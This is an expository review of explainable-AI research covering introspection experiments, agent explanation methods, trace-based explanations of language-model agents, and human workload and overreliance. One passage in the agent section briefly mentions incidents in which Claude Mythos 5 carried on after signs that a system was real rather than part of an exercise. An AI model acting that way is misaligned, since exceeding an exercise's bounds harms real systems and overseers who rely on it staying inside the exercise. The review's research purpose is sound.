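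Researchers re-examined experiments in which models sorted sentences by a measure taken from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the researchers based the measure on randomly shuffled labels, so that a sentence's meaning no longer indicated the answer, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common group.

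The second condition is harder to test. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers added the pattern for a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model named the concept. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with public weights often reported tampering in these trials too, so they may have detected something odd without knowing whether it came from the prompt or their activations. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude model from the original experiment, because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

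To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare a model with outsiders that have the same training data and similar activations, on questions whose answers can't be worked out from the text. If the model still did better, that would support privileged access but not the second condition. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could also detect tampering without monitoring itself in any richer sense. Singh and colleagues therefore also want evidence from inside the network of a process that represents the model's own states and is separate from the one that produces its answers. Researchers could look for this by disabling the suspected process and checking whether the self-reports fail while the answers stay the same.

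## How can the behaviour of systems that act over many steps be explained?

A classifier is done once it gives a label, but a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that uses tools takes one action after another, and each action affects what it faces next. For example, a rover may drive past a promising rock to save its battery for a better site further on. Its latest photograph may not show that reason.

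Researchers often call such a system an agent and describe it as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, its policy picks an action *a*, and the surroundings produce the next state, often partly by chance. Some steps bring a reward. The action value *Q(s, a)* is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards, so an action can have a high value because of a reward that comes much later.

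Forecasting a system's behaviour requires predicting its surroundings as well as knowing its policy. In one version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man that researchers use to test explanations, a ghost chases the player with 80% probability and otherwise moves at random, so the chance that it chases the player ten times in a row is about 11%. Even someone with a complete copy of the player's policy therefore can't be sure of the player's next ten moves.

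### Showing the moments that matter

A supervisor could learn about an agent by watching it, but might spend an hour looking at a self-driving car stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a program that selects short clips of the moments when the choice of action matters most. It scores the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst action values:

*I(s)* = max *Q(s, a)* − min *Q(s, a)*

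If the available actions are worth 10 and 9, the state scores 1, because either choice is fine. If they are worth 10 and −50, it scores 60. The program works as follows:

1. Run the agent in simulation and score every state it reaches.
2. Keep a state if it scores higher than the least important one kept so far, which it replaces once there are five.
3. Save a clip of 40 consecutive states around it, so the viewer can see how the situation arose and what the agent did.
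4. Let 50 states pass before considering another, so the clips don't overlap.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already kept, so that the five clips don't all show nearly identical escapes from ghosts.

To test the clips, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. They showed 40 people clips of two players at a time, with the scores hidden, and paid a bonus for choosing the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best player, probably because it took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied clips improved choices between the two weaker players, which were the hardest to tell apart.

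Each clip is a perception-level explanation, but the collection is meant to help with projection. The test measured only whether people could predict which player would do better, a coarse kind of projection. Amir and Amir suggest that later studies ask people to predict an agent's actions.

The formula also needs a known reward and reliable action values, and it counts the worst available action even if no sensible agent would take it. A state with actions worth 10, 9 and −50 scores 60, the gap between the best and worst, although the real choice is between 10 and 9. The values are the agent's own, so a badly trained agent may give a dangerous situation a low score, and the clips would then leave out what a supervisor most needs to see.

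Clips chosen separately for two agents can also hide the differences between them. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), the agents may act alike in the most important states even if one is much better overall. The paper's method selects states in which the agents would act differently, and people identified the better agent more successfully with it than with HIGHLIGHTS.

Clips show what an agent did but not what information it used. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020) therefore combines them with saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affected each action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method, CoVIZ, that compares the outcome of the agent's action with that of an alternative. This comes closer to explaining why the agent chose one action over the other.

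How people generalise also affects what they learn from clips. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* compares two kinds of simulated viewer. One assumes that the agent will repeat what it did in similar states. The other works out which rewards would make the agent's actions sensible and predicts that it will pursue them elsewhere. Both reconstructed the agent's policy most accurately from examples chosen for their own way of reasoning. In a simple grid world, examples chosen for one kind of viewer did not work well for the other. Two people could therefore watch the same clips of the rover and make different predictions, though the simulated viewers were programs and people may reason in some other way.

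### Describing a policy in words

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a way for people to question a robot about its policy. They can ask "When do you do X?" or "What do you do when Y?" and get an answer that covers many states.

This requires predicates, which are statements that are either true or false in each state, such as "the battery is low". To answer "When do you recharge?", a program collects the states in which the policy recharges and looks for a short combination of predicates that separates them from the rest. Suppose the rover recharges in two kinds of state:

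- the battery is low, the rover is in sunlight, and there is a rock nearby
- the battery is low, the rover is in sunlight, and there is no rock nearby

The rock makes no difference, so the program can leave it out and answer "when the battery is low and I am in sunlight". To answer "What do you do when the battery is low?", the program finds the states in which the battery is low and summarises the actions for those states.

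These answers are at the projection level because they apply to situations the user hasn't seen. They depend on someone having named the right predicates. If the rover's policy responds to shadows but no predicate covers them, the program can only approximate the rule with the predicates it has. Each added predicate also doubles the number of possible combinations.

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the method on robots controlled by hand-written logic, a learned table of action values and a deep neural network. They intended it partly to help non-experts diagnose faults. The demonstrations show that one method can describe very different controllers, but not that people predict a robot's behaviour better after reading its answers.

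### Correcting what the user believes

Many robots use a planner, a program that searches for the best sequence of actions in an explicit model of the task. The model lists the possible actions, when each is available, what it changes and what resources it uses. A plan can be the best one in this model and still puzzle a user who understands the task differently.

Earlier planning systems justified a plan in terms of their own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a soliloquy and proposes correcting the user's model instead. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the robot's best plan also the best plan in the corrected model. The usual aim is to find the smallest such set.

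Suppose the rover can reach a site by three routes, and the scientist is wrong about all of them:

| Route | Energy cost in the rover's model | Energy cost the scientist expects |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Impassable | 30 |
| Valley | 40 | 35 |
| Ridge | 50 | 38 |

The rover takes the valley, but the scientist expected it to take the slope. The scientist only needs to be told that the slope is impassable. The valley then looks best to the scientist too, with a score of 35 against 38 for the ridge (lower is better). The explanation leaves out the scientist's other two errors because the rover's plan makes sense without correcting them.

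Such an explanation works at the comprehension level, but its brevity limits its use for prediction. If the scientist later learns that the valley really costs 40, the ridge, which she believes costs 38, will look better and the rover's choice will be puzzling again. Researchers call an explanation monotonic if further true information can't undo it in this way. Here a monotonic explanation would also have to give the ridge's real cost.

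The planner has to search the possible sets of corrections for one that makes the plan optimal. With ten differences between the models there are 1,024 sets, and checking each one may require solving a planning problem. Several sets may also tie as the smallest that works. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

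The most demanding assumption is that the planner knows what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues evaluated how well their algorithms compute explanations, which doesn't require finding out what a real person believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical study with the same main title as their paper, notes that even a planner with a model of the user still has to allow for that person's cognitive abilities and preferences, which are often very hard to capture.

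### Asking for a different plan

A user who asks "Why not take the ridge?" has named the alternative they have in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the question into a constraint. The planner solves the problem again, this time requiring the rover to take the ridge, and the user compares the new plan with the original. With the figures above, the ridge would take 50 units instead of 40.

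This explains why the rover chose the valley and answers a projection-level question about what the rover would do under a new constraint. The planner needs only the user's question, not information about their beliefs. But if the scientist still thinks the ridge costs 38, the new plan shows they are wrong but may not show which assumption misled them. The planner also has to solve a new problem for each question.

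People rarely phrase their questions as formal constraints, so researchers now use language models to translate them. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses several agents based on GPT-4.1-mini. One suggests questions, another turns a user's goal into a logical formula about the order of events, and another puts the planner's explanation into words suited to the user. The goal translator also describes the formula briefly in ordinary language, so the user can notice a misunderstanding. The planner still produces the plans, so its answer can be correct for the formula even if the formula isn't what the user meant.

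*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite comparisons between pairs of plans. The comparisons come from an ontology, a structured store of facts about the robot and its task. The prompt instructs the model to shorten and simplify the text without changing its meaning, but the model may still change it. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 10 for five plans to 45 for ten.

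### Explaining actions by goals

In the psychologist Bertram Malle's account, people usually explain a deliberate action by what the person wanted, believed or valued. They may also mention the background to those reasons, or whatever made the action possible (as described by Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024, in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*). A belief-desire-intention agent can give the same kind of explanation using its stored beliefs and goals. If a system doesn't store these, somebody has to infer its goal from its actions.

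Alshehri and colleagues built a program that explains this inference. For each observed action, it asks how much more likely the action would be under one goal than under another. A standard measure of this is the weight of evidence,

log [ P(action | goal A) / P(action | goal B) ]

Suppose the rover is heading for one of two rocks and turns right. If it would turn right 80% of the time when heading for the right-hand rock and 10% of the time when heading for the left-hand one, the turn is eight times as likely under the first goal. Driving straight ahead might be equally likely under both goals, so its weight would be log 1, or zero. The program bases its explanation on the observation with the highest weight, here the turn.

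The program's design came from 864 explanations that people gave of behaviour in two games, Sokoban and StarCraft. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, its explanations matched people's in over 73% of scenarios. It also did better than the alternatives in two studies. One measured how well people felt it explained its behaviour, and in the other people made decisions about suspected illegal fishing.

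An observer who infers an agent's goal can use it to explain past actions and predict later ones. This method needs a list of possible goals and an estimate of how an agent would pursue each. It explains why an observer should attribute a goal to the agent, but it does not find that goal inside the agent. Alshehri and colleagues acknowledge that people use beliefs and desires to understand behaviour even though these may not cause it.

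The way a robot moves can also make its goal easier to infer. In 2013 Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. The rover's predictable path to the right-hand rock is a straight line, but it may start out much like the path to the other rock. A legible path swings right early, so the observer sees the strongest evidence of the goal first. This path is longer, and the detour may surprise an engineer who already knows the destination.

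Both kinds of motion can help an observer with projection without any words. Both rely on the observer expecting broadly efficient behaviour, and legible motion also relies on the observer knowing the possible goals. Planning researchers use a concept similar to predictable motion, called an explicable plan, which seems reasonable in the user's own model. If the robot can't follow such a plan, as when the slope is impassable, it has to correct the user's model instead. Designers can also rearrange an environment so that an agent's actions reveal its goal sooner. This is called goal recognition design, which Alshehri and colleagues trace to a 2014 paper by Keren, Gal and Karpas.

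### A car that displays its concepts

In September 2026, engineers at Motional, a company that develops self-driving taxis, and researchers at MIT published a system in *Nature* that explains a car's decisions as it drives. Julie Shah, who helped develop the three-level framework, is one of its senior authors. The system is called CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it fits into the neural network that plans the car's path:

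1. The planner turns data from cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the scene.
2. CW-Net, inserted in the middle of the planner, converts this summary into named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses these concepts to choose a path.
4. A display shows the concepts to the person in the car.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes labelled with concepts, and trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving ability differed by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms.

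The concepts help determine the path, so the explanation is part of the computation rather than added afterwards. This is a big advantage over a language model's written justification. But the explanation is of the modified planner, which behaves much like the original but may reach its decisions differently.

The team tested CW-Net on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, using an older experimental planner with known weaknesses. On one occasion the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed it, which disproved the driver's explanation. The display gave a better explanation, showing "approaching stopped vehicle" although there was no such vehicle. Tomov attributes this error to the planner's training data.

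In another case, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, so the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. The display suggested it wasn't, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked.

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but the cyclist case is an exception. CW-Net can be faithful to the planner without fully explaining the car's behaviour, because other systems also control the brakes. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a similar problem with a system they didn't know about. In the cyclist case, the useful clue was that a concept missing from the display should have appeared, which helps only a driver who notices its absence.

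The team also ran larger online simulations with non-experts, using real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved their predictions of the car's behaviour. Predicting what the car will do tests projection more directly than judging which of two Pac-Man players would do better.

### What carries over to language-model agents

A language-model agent works towards a goal by writing text, calling tools such as a search engine, and reading the results. It usually has no table of action values, no explicit model of its task and no fixed list of predicates. Researchers can find substitutes for some of these, but the substitutes are weaker.

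| Method | Level it serves | What it needs | Nearest substitute for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | 1, in support of 3 | A known reward and action values | Reruns from chosen steps with different actions |
| Policy descriptions | 3 | Predicates | Yes-or-no questions that another model answers about each step |
| Model reconciliation | 2 | Models of the task and of the user's beliefs | A comparison of the agent's instructions with what the user expects |
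| Contrastive plans | 2 and 3 | A planner that accepts constraints | Reruns with an added instruction |
| CW-Net | 2, in support of 3 | Concepts labelled in the training data | Probes or autoencoder features |

To estimate action values by rerunning a 100-step transcript, with three alternatives at each step and ten runs of each alternative, an investigator would need 3,000 runs. They would also need an environment they can reset, which is easy for a coding exercise but not for an agent that sends emails to real people.

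One advantage of language-model agents is that much of what they do is already in text. But the text can be very long, and asking another language model to explain it often produces a poor account. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured method on 548 traces, which are logs of an agent's actions and their results. The agents were answering multi-step questions, often using tools.

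The method first breaks the user's request into separate requirements. For a question about when a film's director was born, these would be to identify the director and to find the date. At each step, a language model then judges two things about each requirement: whether the agent's next action treats it as settled, and whether anything in the log supports it. The model has to point to the exact entry it relies on, and ordinary code rejects claims with a missing or unsuitable reference. The code then compares the two judgements:

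| Does the agent treat the requirement as settled? | Is there evidence in the log? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Grounded |
| No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | Missed evidence |

If the agent starts looking for a person's date of birth before any source has named that person as the director, the first requirement is ungrounded. The full version also separates evidence the agent wrote from evidence a tool returned. Finally, a language model turns this structured report into a short narrative, using only what the report contains.

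To check the reports, a person built a reference version of 32 traces by hand. The method reproduced 82% of the reference entries on average, compared with 6% when a language model filled in the same form in one go. One mistake anywhere in an entry made the whole entry wrong, so the simpler reports could score 6% even if much of their content was true. The method reproduced only 64% on a set of traces that mostly recorded the agent's reasoning rather than its tool use.

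People also rated the narratives. They judged 46% of those written directly from the trace to be unfaithful to it, although they considered 73% of them reasonably complete. Overall, they rated 97% of the narratives from the full method favourably, compared with 31% of the direct ones. A language model acting as judge gave higher ratings than people did. Of the direct narratives that both had rated, it rated 83% favourably overall, while people rated 22% favourably. In 99 of the 548 cases, the model writing the direct narratives failed to produce one in 20 attempts, in some cases because the trace was too long for it to process.

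In this study, a "faithful" explanation is one that matches the log, and Vineis and colleagues state that their method can explain only what the log records. The method shows what evidence the agent had when it acted, so it mainly provides a better perception-level explanation, with part of a comprehension-level one. In the Anthropic incidents, a report like this might have flagged the steps at which Claude Mythos 5 received signs that a system was real and carried on, provided that "stay inside the exercise" was a listed requirement. It could not have shown whether the model believed it was in a simulation. The method also does not forecast what an agent would do on another task.

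Forecasting behaviour requires finding patterns across many transcripts. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for such patterns in agents that negotiate with one another during training. A language model summarises each transcript, reducing it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, and then condenses each batch of 36 summaries into a single 10,000-token summary. A stronger model reads the 50 batch summaries and proposes hypotheses about how the agents' behaviour changed.

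This reduces roughly 90 million tokens to half a million. The summarising model is prompted to keep diplomatic exchanges, strategic decisions and anomalies, so the final hypotheses depend on what it classifies as strategic or anomalous. The first stage could drop a habit that looks ordinary in each transcript, even if that habit would best predict what the agents do next.

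## How much explanation can people use while they work?

An investigator can take days to read about what an agent did. A driver whose car brakes unexpectedly has a few seconds to read an explanation while watching the road. Even a correct explanation is useless to the driver if it takes too long to read, and it may cause an accident by distracting them.

Human factors researchers discuss this problem in terms of workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available. Reasons and forecasts usually add more workload than a report of an action. A driver who is told "the car is braking" has only one fact to take in. To use a reason, the driver also has to connect the braking with something on the road, and to use a forecast, they have to remember the conditions under which it holds. Haffaci (2021) analysed what ship pilots need to know and considers projection,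 or predicting what will happen next, the most demanding level because pilots have to derive it from the other two.

An explanation can also save effort by doing a calculation for the user, as a forecast of the rover's battery does. Experimental results differ on which effect is larger. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) cites experiments in which explanations reduced workload, some in which they increased it, and some that found little effect.

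Designers can limit the size of each explanation and how many a person receives over time. Sanneman and Shah point out that LIME limits size by capping the number of features in each explanation, while SP-LIME limits how many explanations a person receives by capping the number of examples. As a rough guide to size, they cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, give or take two.

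### Working out what each person needs to know

With so little room, designers have to decide what to leave out. Goal-directed task analysis is a method for doing this. Endsley, in *Determining SA Requirements*, bases it on the user's goals and decisions. The analyst takes these steps:

1. List the person's main goals and break them into smaller ones.
2. For each smaller goal, list the decisions the person has to make.
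3. For each decision, list what the person needs to perceive, comprehend and project.

An air traffic controller might use software that suggests ways to keep aircraft apart. One goal would be to resolve a conflict between two aircraft, and one decision would be whether to accept the software's suggestion that the first aircraft descend.

| Level | What the controller needs to know |
|---|---|
| 1, perception | Which aircraft would descend, and to what height |
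| 2, comprehension | Why the software prefers a descent to a turn |
| 3, projection | Whether the descent would bring the aircraft close to a third one, and what the software would suggest if the pilot refused |

An engineer who maintains the software would get a different list. The National Academies give a military example, in which an air operations officer needs to know how the weather will affect flights, while an army officer needs to know how it will affect troops and supply vehicles. They recommend tailoring each display to its user's role, with filters that let people see a colleague's information when they need it.

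The method can only cover decisions the analyst foresees. An analyst who assumed pilots would never have to deal with MCAS, the system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, would see no reason to tell them about it.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley also devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the usual test of whether people have the information they need. The experimenter runs a realistic simulation, stops it at a random moment and blanks the screens. The user then answers questions at all three levels, and the experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation.

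The controller might have to recall which aircraft the software proposed moving, say why, and predict whether that aircraft would come too close to another. The experimenter can check the recall against the simulator's records and the prediction by running the simulation forward, but can mark the explanation only if somebody knows the software's real reason.

A cheaper method is to have people rate their own awareness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes the most popular questionnaire, SART, which combines ten ratings into one score:

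SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

Here *U* is how well people think they understand the situation, *D* is the demand on their attention and *S* is the attention they have to give. The formula measures how aware people feel, which may differ greatly from how aware they are. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) cites research on accidents in which operators often didn't notice that they had lost track of the situation.

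The National Academies cite a review that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That makes awareness worth measuring, but an explanation that improves it may still distract people from their work. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) raises the concern that a display can help people monitor a robot without making them more aware of their surroundings.

### Explanations that raised awareness but slowed experts

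Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested awareness and performance separately because stopping people to ask questions disrupts their work. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a robot helper had to build a house from 89 parts. The helper gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build.

The helper followed two small decision trees that the researchers had written. One estimated what the person was doing, and the other used that estimate to choose the helper's action. In the first experiment, 48 people each watched about ten minutes of play with no explanation, ten minutes with a short phrase giving the trees' current results, and ten minutes with the trees themselves. The game stopped every two minutes for SAGAT questions.

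| Explanation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Decision trees | No clear change | Higher | Higher |

Level 1 probably didn't improve because people could already see both players' screens. The level 3 questions were about what the helper would do next, what it would do if conditions changed, and what conditions would produce a desired action. People can't answer these from a phrase about the current action, but they can from a tree, by following its branches forward or backward. This supports Sanneman and Shah's claim that a reason for one action may not be enough to predict others. However, these trees were tiny and described the helper exactly, which is rarely possible for a system that has learned its behaviour.

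In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the helper as quickly as they could. Paleja and colleagues classed 17 of them as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast they had built a house alone. Novices finished sooner with the phrase than with no explanation, but the trees did not speed them up. Experts were slower with explanations than without.

Experts were also slower when the display showed both of the helper's trees instead of only the one that chose its actions. Each tree had three questions and four possible results, so two trees contained 14 items, twice Miller's seven. Players could look back at the trees instead of memorising them, but each look took time.

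Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a cooperative helper, so they gained little from reading about it. This is plausible, but the second experiment didn't measure awareness, and the researchers split a small sample into experts and novices only after seeing their building times.

Participants still rated the helper as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with the trees, so a designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen a display that helped neither group build faster.

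### Reasons and forecasts in an automated car

In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) based their explanations on Sanneman and Shah's preliminary framework. They showed 340 people online videos of a self-driving car in six situations. In one, the car stopped suddenly before a pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus. A control group got no explanation. The other six groups got explanations at level 1, levels 1 and 2, or all three levels, either as text or as text with a synthetic voice.

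The level 1 text about the pedestrian was "Running pedestrian detected". Level 2 added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and level 3 added that the risk of hitting them was 90%. Each video stopped partway for three SAGAT questions, one per level.

All explanations improved awareness compared with the control group, but the three levels didn't differ significantly from one another. People trusted the car most when they got reasons without forecasts. They also reported a higher workload with reasons than with level 1 information alone or no explanation. Adding forecasts didn't significantly increase it further.

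The two studies disagree about whether a level 3 explanation adds anything, probably partly because they asked for different kinds of prediction. Paleja and colleagues asked what the helper would do, which depended on its rules. Avetisyan and colleagues asked what danger would need attention, and a viewer who knows that a pedestrian is about to cross can work that out without help. Their viewers also only had to watch clips of 30 to 45 seconds, so the test may have been too easy to show a difference between the levels.

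People were less satisfied with the longest explanation when it came only as text, but more satisfied when they could also hear it. This fits the psychologist Christopher Wickens's theory that people have partly separate capacities for taking in sights and sounds. With the shorter explanations, hearing the text repeated may have annoyed people.

A shorter message can be less safe. Avetisyan and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers drove worse when their car told them only what it was doing, because they tried to take back control without knowing why the car had acted. Drivers who were also told the reason drove most safely but had the highest workload.

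The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports on experiments by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which people worked with an AI system's predictions. Showing them similar past cases improved their accuracy on both tasks. Highlighting the important features made them less accurate than the control group on one task and did not clearly help on the other.

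### The whole truth or a short version

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished between the soundness and completeness of an explanation. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), so replacing a complicated rule with a simpler one makes it less sound. It is complete if it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"), so leaving out part of the process makes it less complete.

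Researchers gave 17 people songs chosen by a program that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, along with explanations on paper. The soundest explanation showed a sample of the real trees, another showed a single tree that approximated them, and the least sound showed a rule based on one feature, such as loudness. More complete explanations also described, for example, how the program worked overall and how confident it was. The researchers scored each person's understanding by counting their correct statements about the program and subtracting the incorrect ones.

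People who received highly sound and highly complete explanations got three of the four best scores. People who received sound but incomplete explanations got some of the worst scores. Those who received complete but oversimplified explanations found them most worth the effort of reading but trusted them least. One of them couldn't understand why the program's explanations kept mentioning only loudness.

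Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but each group had four or five people, so the result is only suggestive. The participants also had up to two hours and little to do besides listen to music. Players racing to finish a house have much less attention to spare, so full explanations could help the study's participants but hinder the players.

Other researchers favour short explanations. Some planning systems give the user only the corrections needed to make a plan look sensible, on the view that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Kulesza and colleagues also cite work by Rosson and colleagues in which programmers learning the language Smalltalk understood programs up to a hundred times faster with short explanations and a chance to try things out than with traditional teaching. The programmers could fill in missing details by experimenting,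 which is rarely safe for someone supervising a car.

### Measuring the trade-off

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah treat the choice as a mathematical problem. Let *X* be the details of a situation, *Y* the quantity the user wants to predict, and *Z* the simplified version that the explanation shows. A method called the information bottleneck looks for the *Z* that maximises

*I(Y; Z)* − β *I(X; Z)*

The first term is how many bits of information *Z* gives about *Y*. The second is the explanation's complexity, measured as the number of bits it keeps about *X*. Raising β favours simpler explanations.

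Suppose a robot values four equally common squares on a map at 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. The explanation can group the squares and show only each group's average value.

| Groups | Complexity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.8 | 1 bit | 0.82 |
| Each square separately | 2 bits | 0 |

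Both pairs of groups provide one bit of information about the value, because each halves the number of possibilities. However, the sensible groups remove almost all the error, while the badly chosen ones remove none. Sanneman and colleagues therefore judged their explanations by the squared error, which they call distortion.

Two online surveys, of 51 and 47 people, tested the idea using maps divided into one to eight coloured regions. Participants ranked what the robot valued, chose the best route and rated their workload. In the first survey, which used two grids, greater distortion went with worse rankings (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97) and worse routes (−0.68 and −0.63). Greater complexity went with higher workload ratings on the grid with randomly scattered values (0.53). On the grid where values changed smoothly, the correlation was only 0.23, which could be due to chance.

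In the second survey, the robot valued colours instead of places. Distortion was still associated with worse rankings, but was not clearly related to the quality of the routes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that some people guessed well. The explanation was also separate from the route map, so people had to translate one into the other. Ranking what a robot values is close to comprehension, while finding the route it should take requires projection, so the extra difficulty is consistent with people struggling to predict behaviour from reasons.

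A designer could use these results to set a maximum workload and then look for the most accurate explanation within it. To do this, the designer must know the robot's true values, which may be unknown when the robot has learned its behaviour. The participants had no time limit, so the surveys don't show how many bits a busy driver could absorb.

Spreading an explanation over time can ease the trade-off. According to *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who could open details step by step took in far more than people who read summaries, but reported a similar mental load. Presenting the same details all at once overloaded readers. A controller could open such details during a quiet period, but not during an emergency.

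*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews driving studies in which people preferred explanations at risky moments to a constant stream, and before the car acted rather than afterwards. Hildebrandt proposes that air traffic software should estimate a controller's workload, partly from the number of aircraft, and adjust the number and prominence of its alerts.

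### Trust that matches ability

Sanneman and Shah argue that people's trust in a system should match what it can do, whereas developers often justify explanations by claiming that they increase trust. People who trust a system too much accept its wrong answers, which researchers call overreliance, and people who trust it too little reject its right ones, which they call underreliance.

Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a person decides whether to accept each answer:

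| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| A persuasive explanation every time | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 |

The person makes 82 correct decisions with or without the explanations, but accepts twice as many wrong answers with them. If the system were right only half the time and the person kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, the explanations would cut correct decisions from about 74 to 59. Hildebrandt similarly warns that, below some level of accuracy, people's readiness to accept a machine's advice may do more harm than the advice does good.

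These figures are invented, but experiments have found the same kind of harm. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were right.

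Seeing a model make mistakes may not protect people either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded people 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. This rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when people were already very confident and got feedback showing that the model was unhelpful. People who need help are usually unsure, so they are especially vulnerable to bad advice. Fixed hints produced a similar pattern, so the model's skill at arguing may not be the main cause.

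A wrong reason can be worse than none because it also misleads people about what will happen next. A driver who wrongly believes the car stopped for a cyclist will expect it to stop for the next one. Atakishiyev and colleagues found that LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, seemed to explain five traffic scenes correctly when asked ordinary questions but gave false explanations when asked trick questions, such as why a car is turning left when it is turning right. A confused passenger could ask a question like that by accident.

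True explanations can also mislead. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) point out that users infer things an explanation never stated. They propose pairing the explanation with a second one that fills in what the first leaves open.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Weighing the evidence takes time and effort, so it suits a doctor reviewing a scan better than a driver about to crash. People can learn how reliable a system is before they use it. A driver who knows that the car has had little training on city streets, for example, can watch more closely there and rely on it more on motorways.

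For the same purpose, Sanneman and Shah recommend telling users what a system is for, how it works and how well it performs. A factory robot's display might show that the robot can lift up to 10 kilograms, can't sense people nearby and puts parts in the right place 90% of the time. They add that a system can be good at its task but bad at explaining its behaviour, so users also need to know how often its explanations are right, which is easier to measure for forecasts than for reasons.
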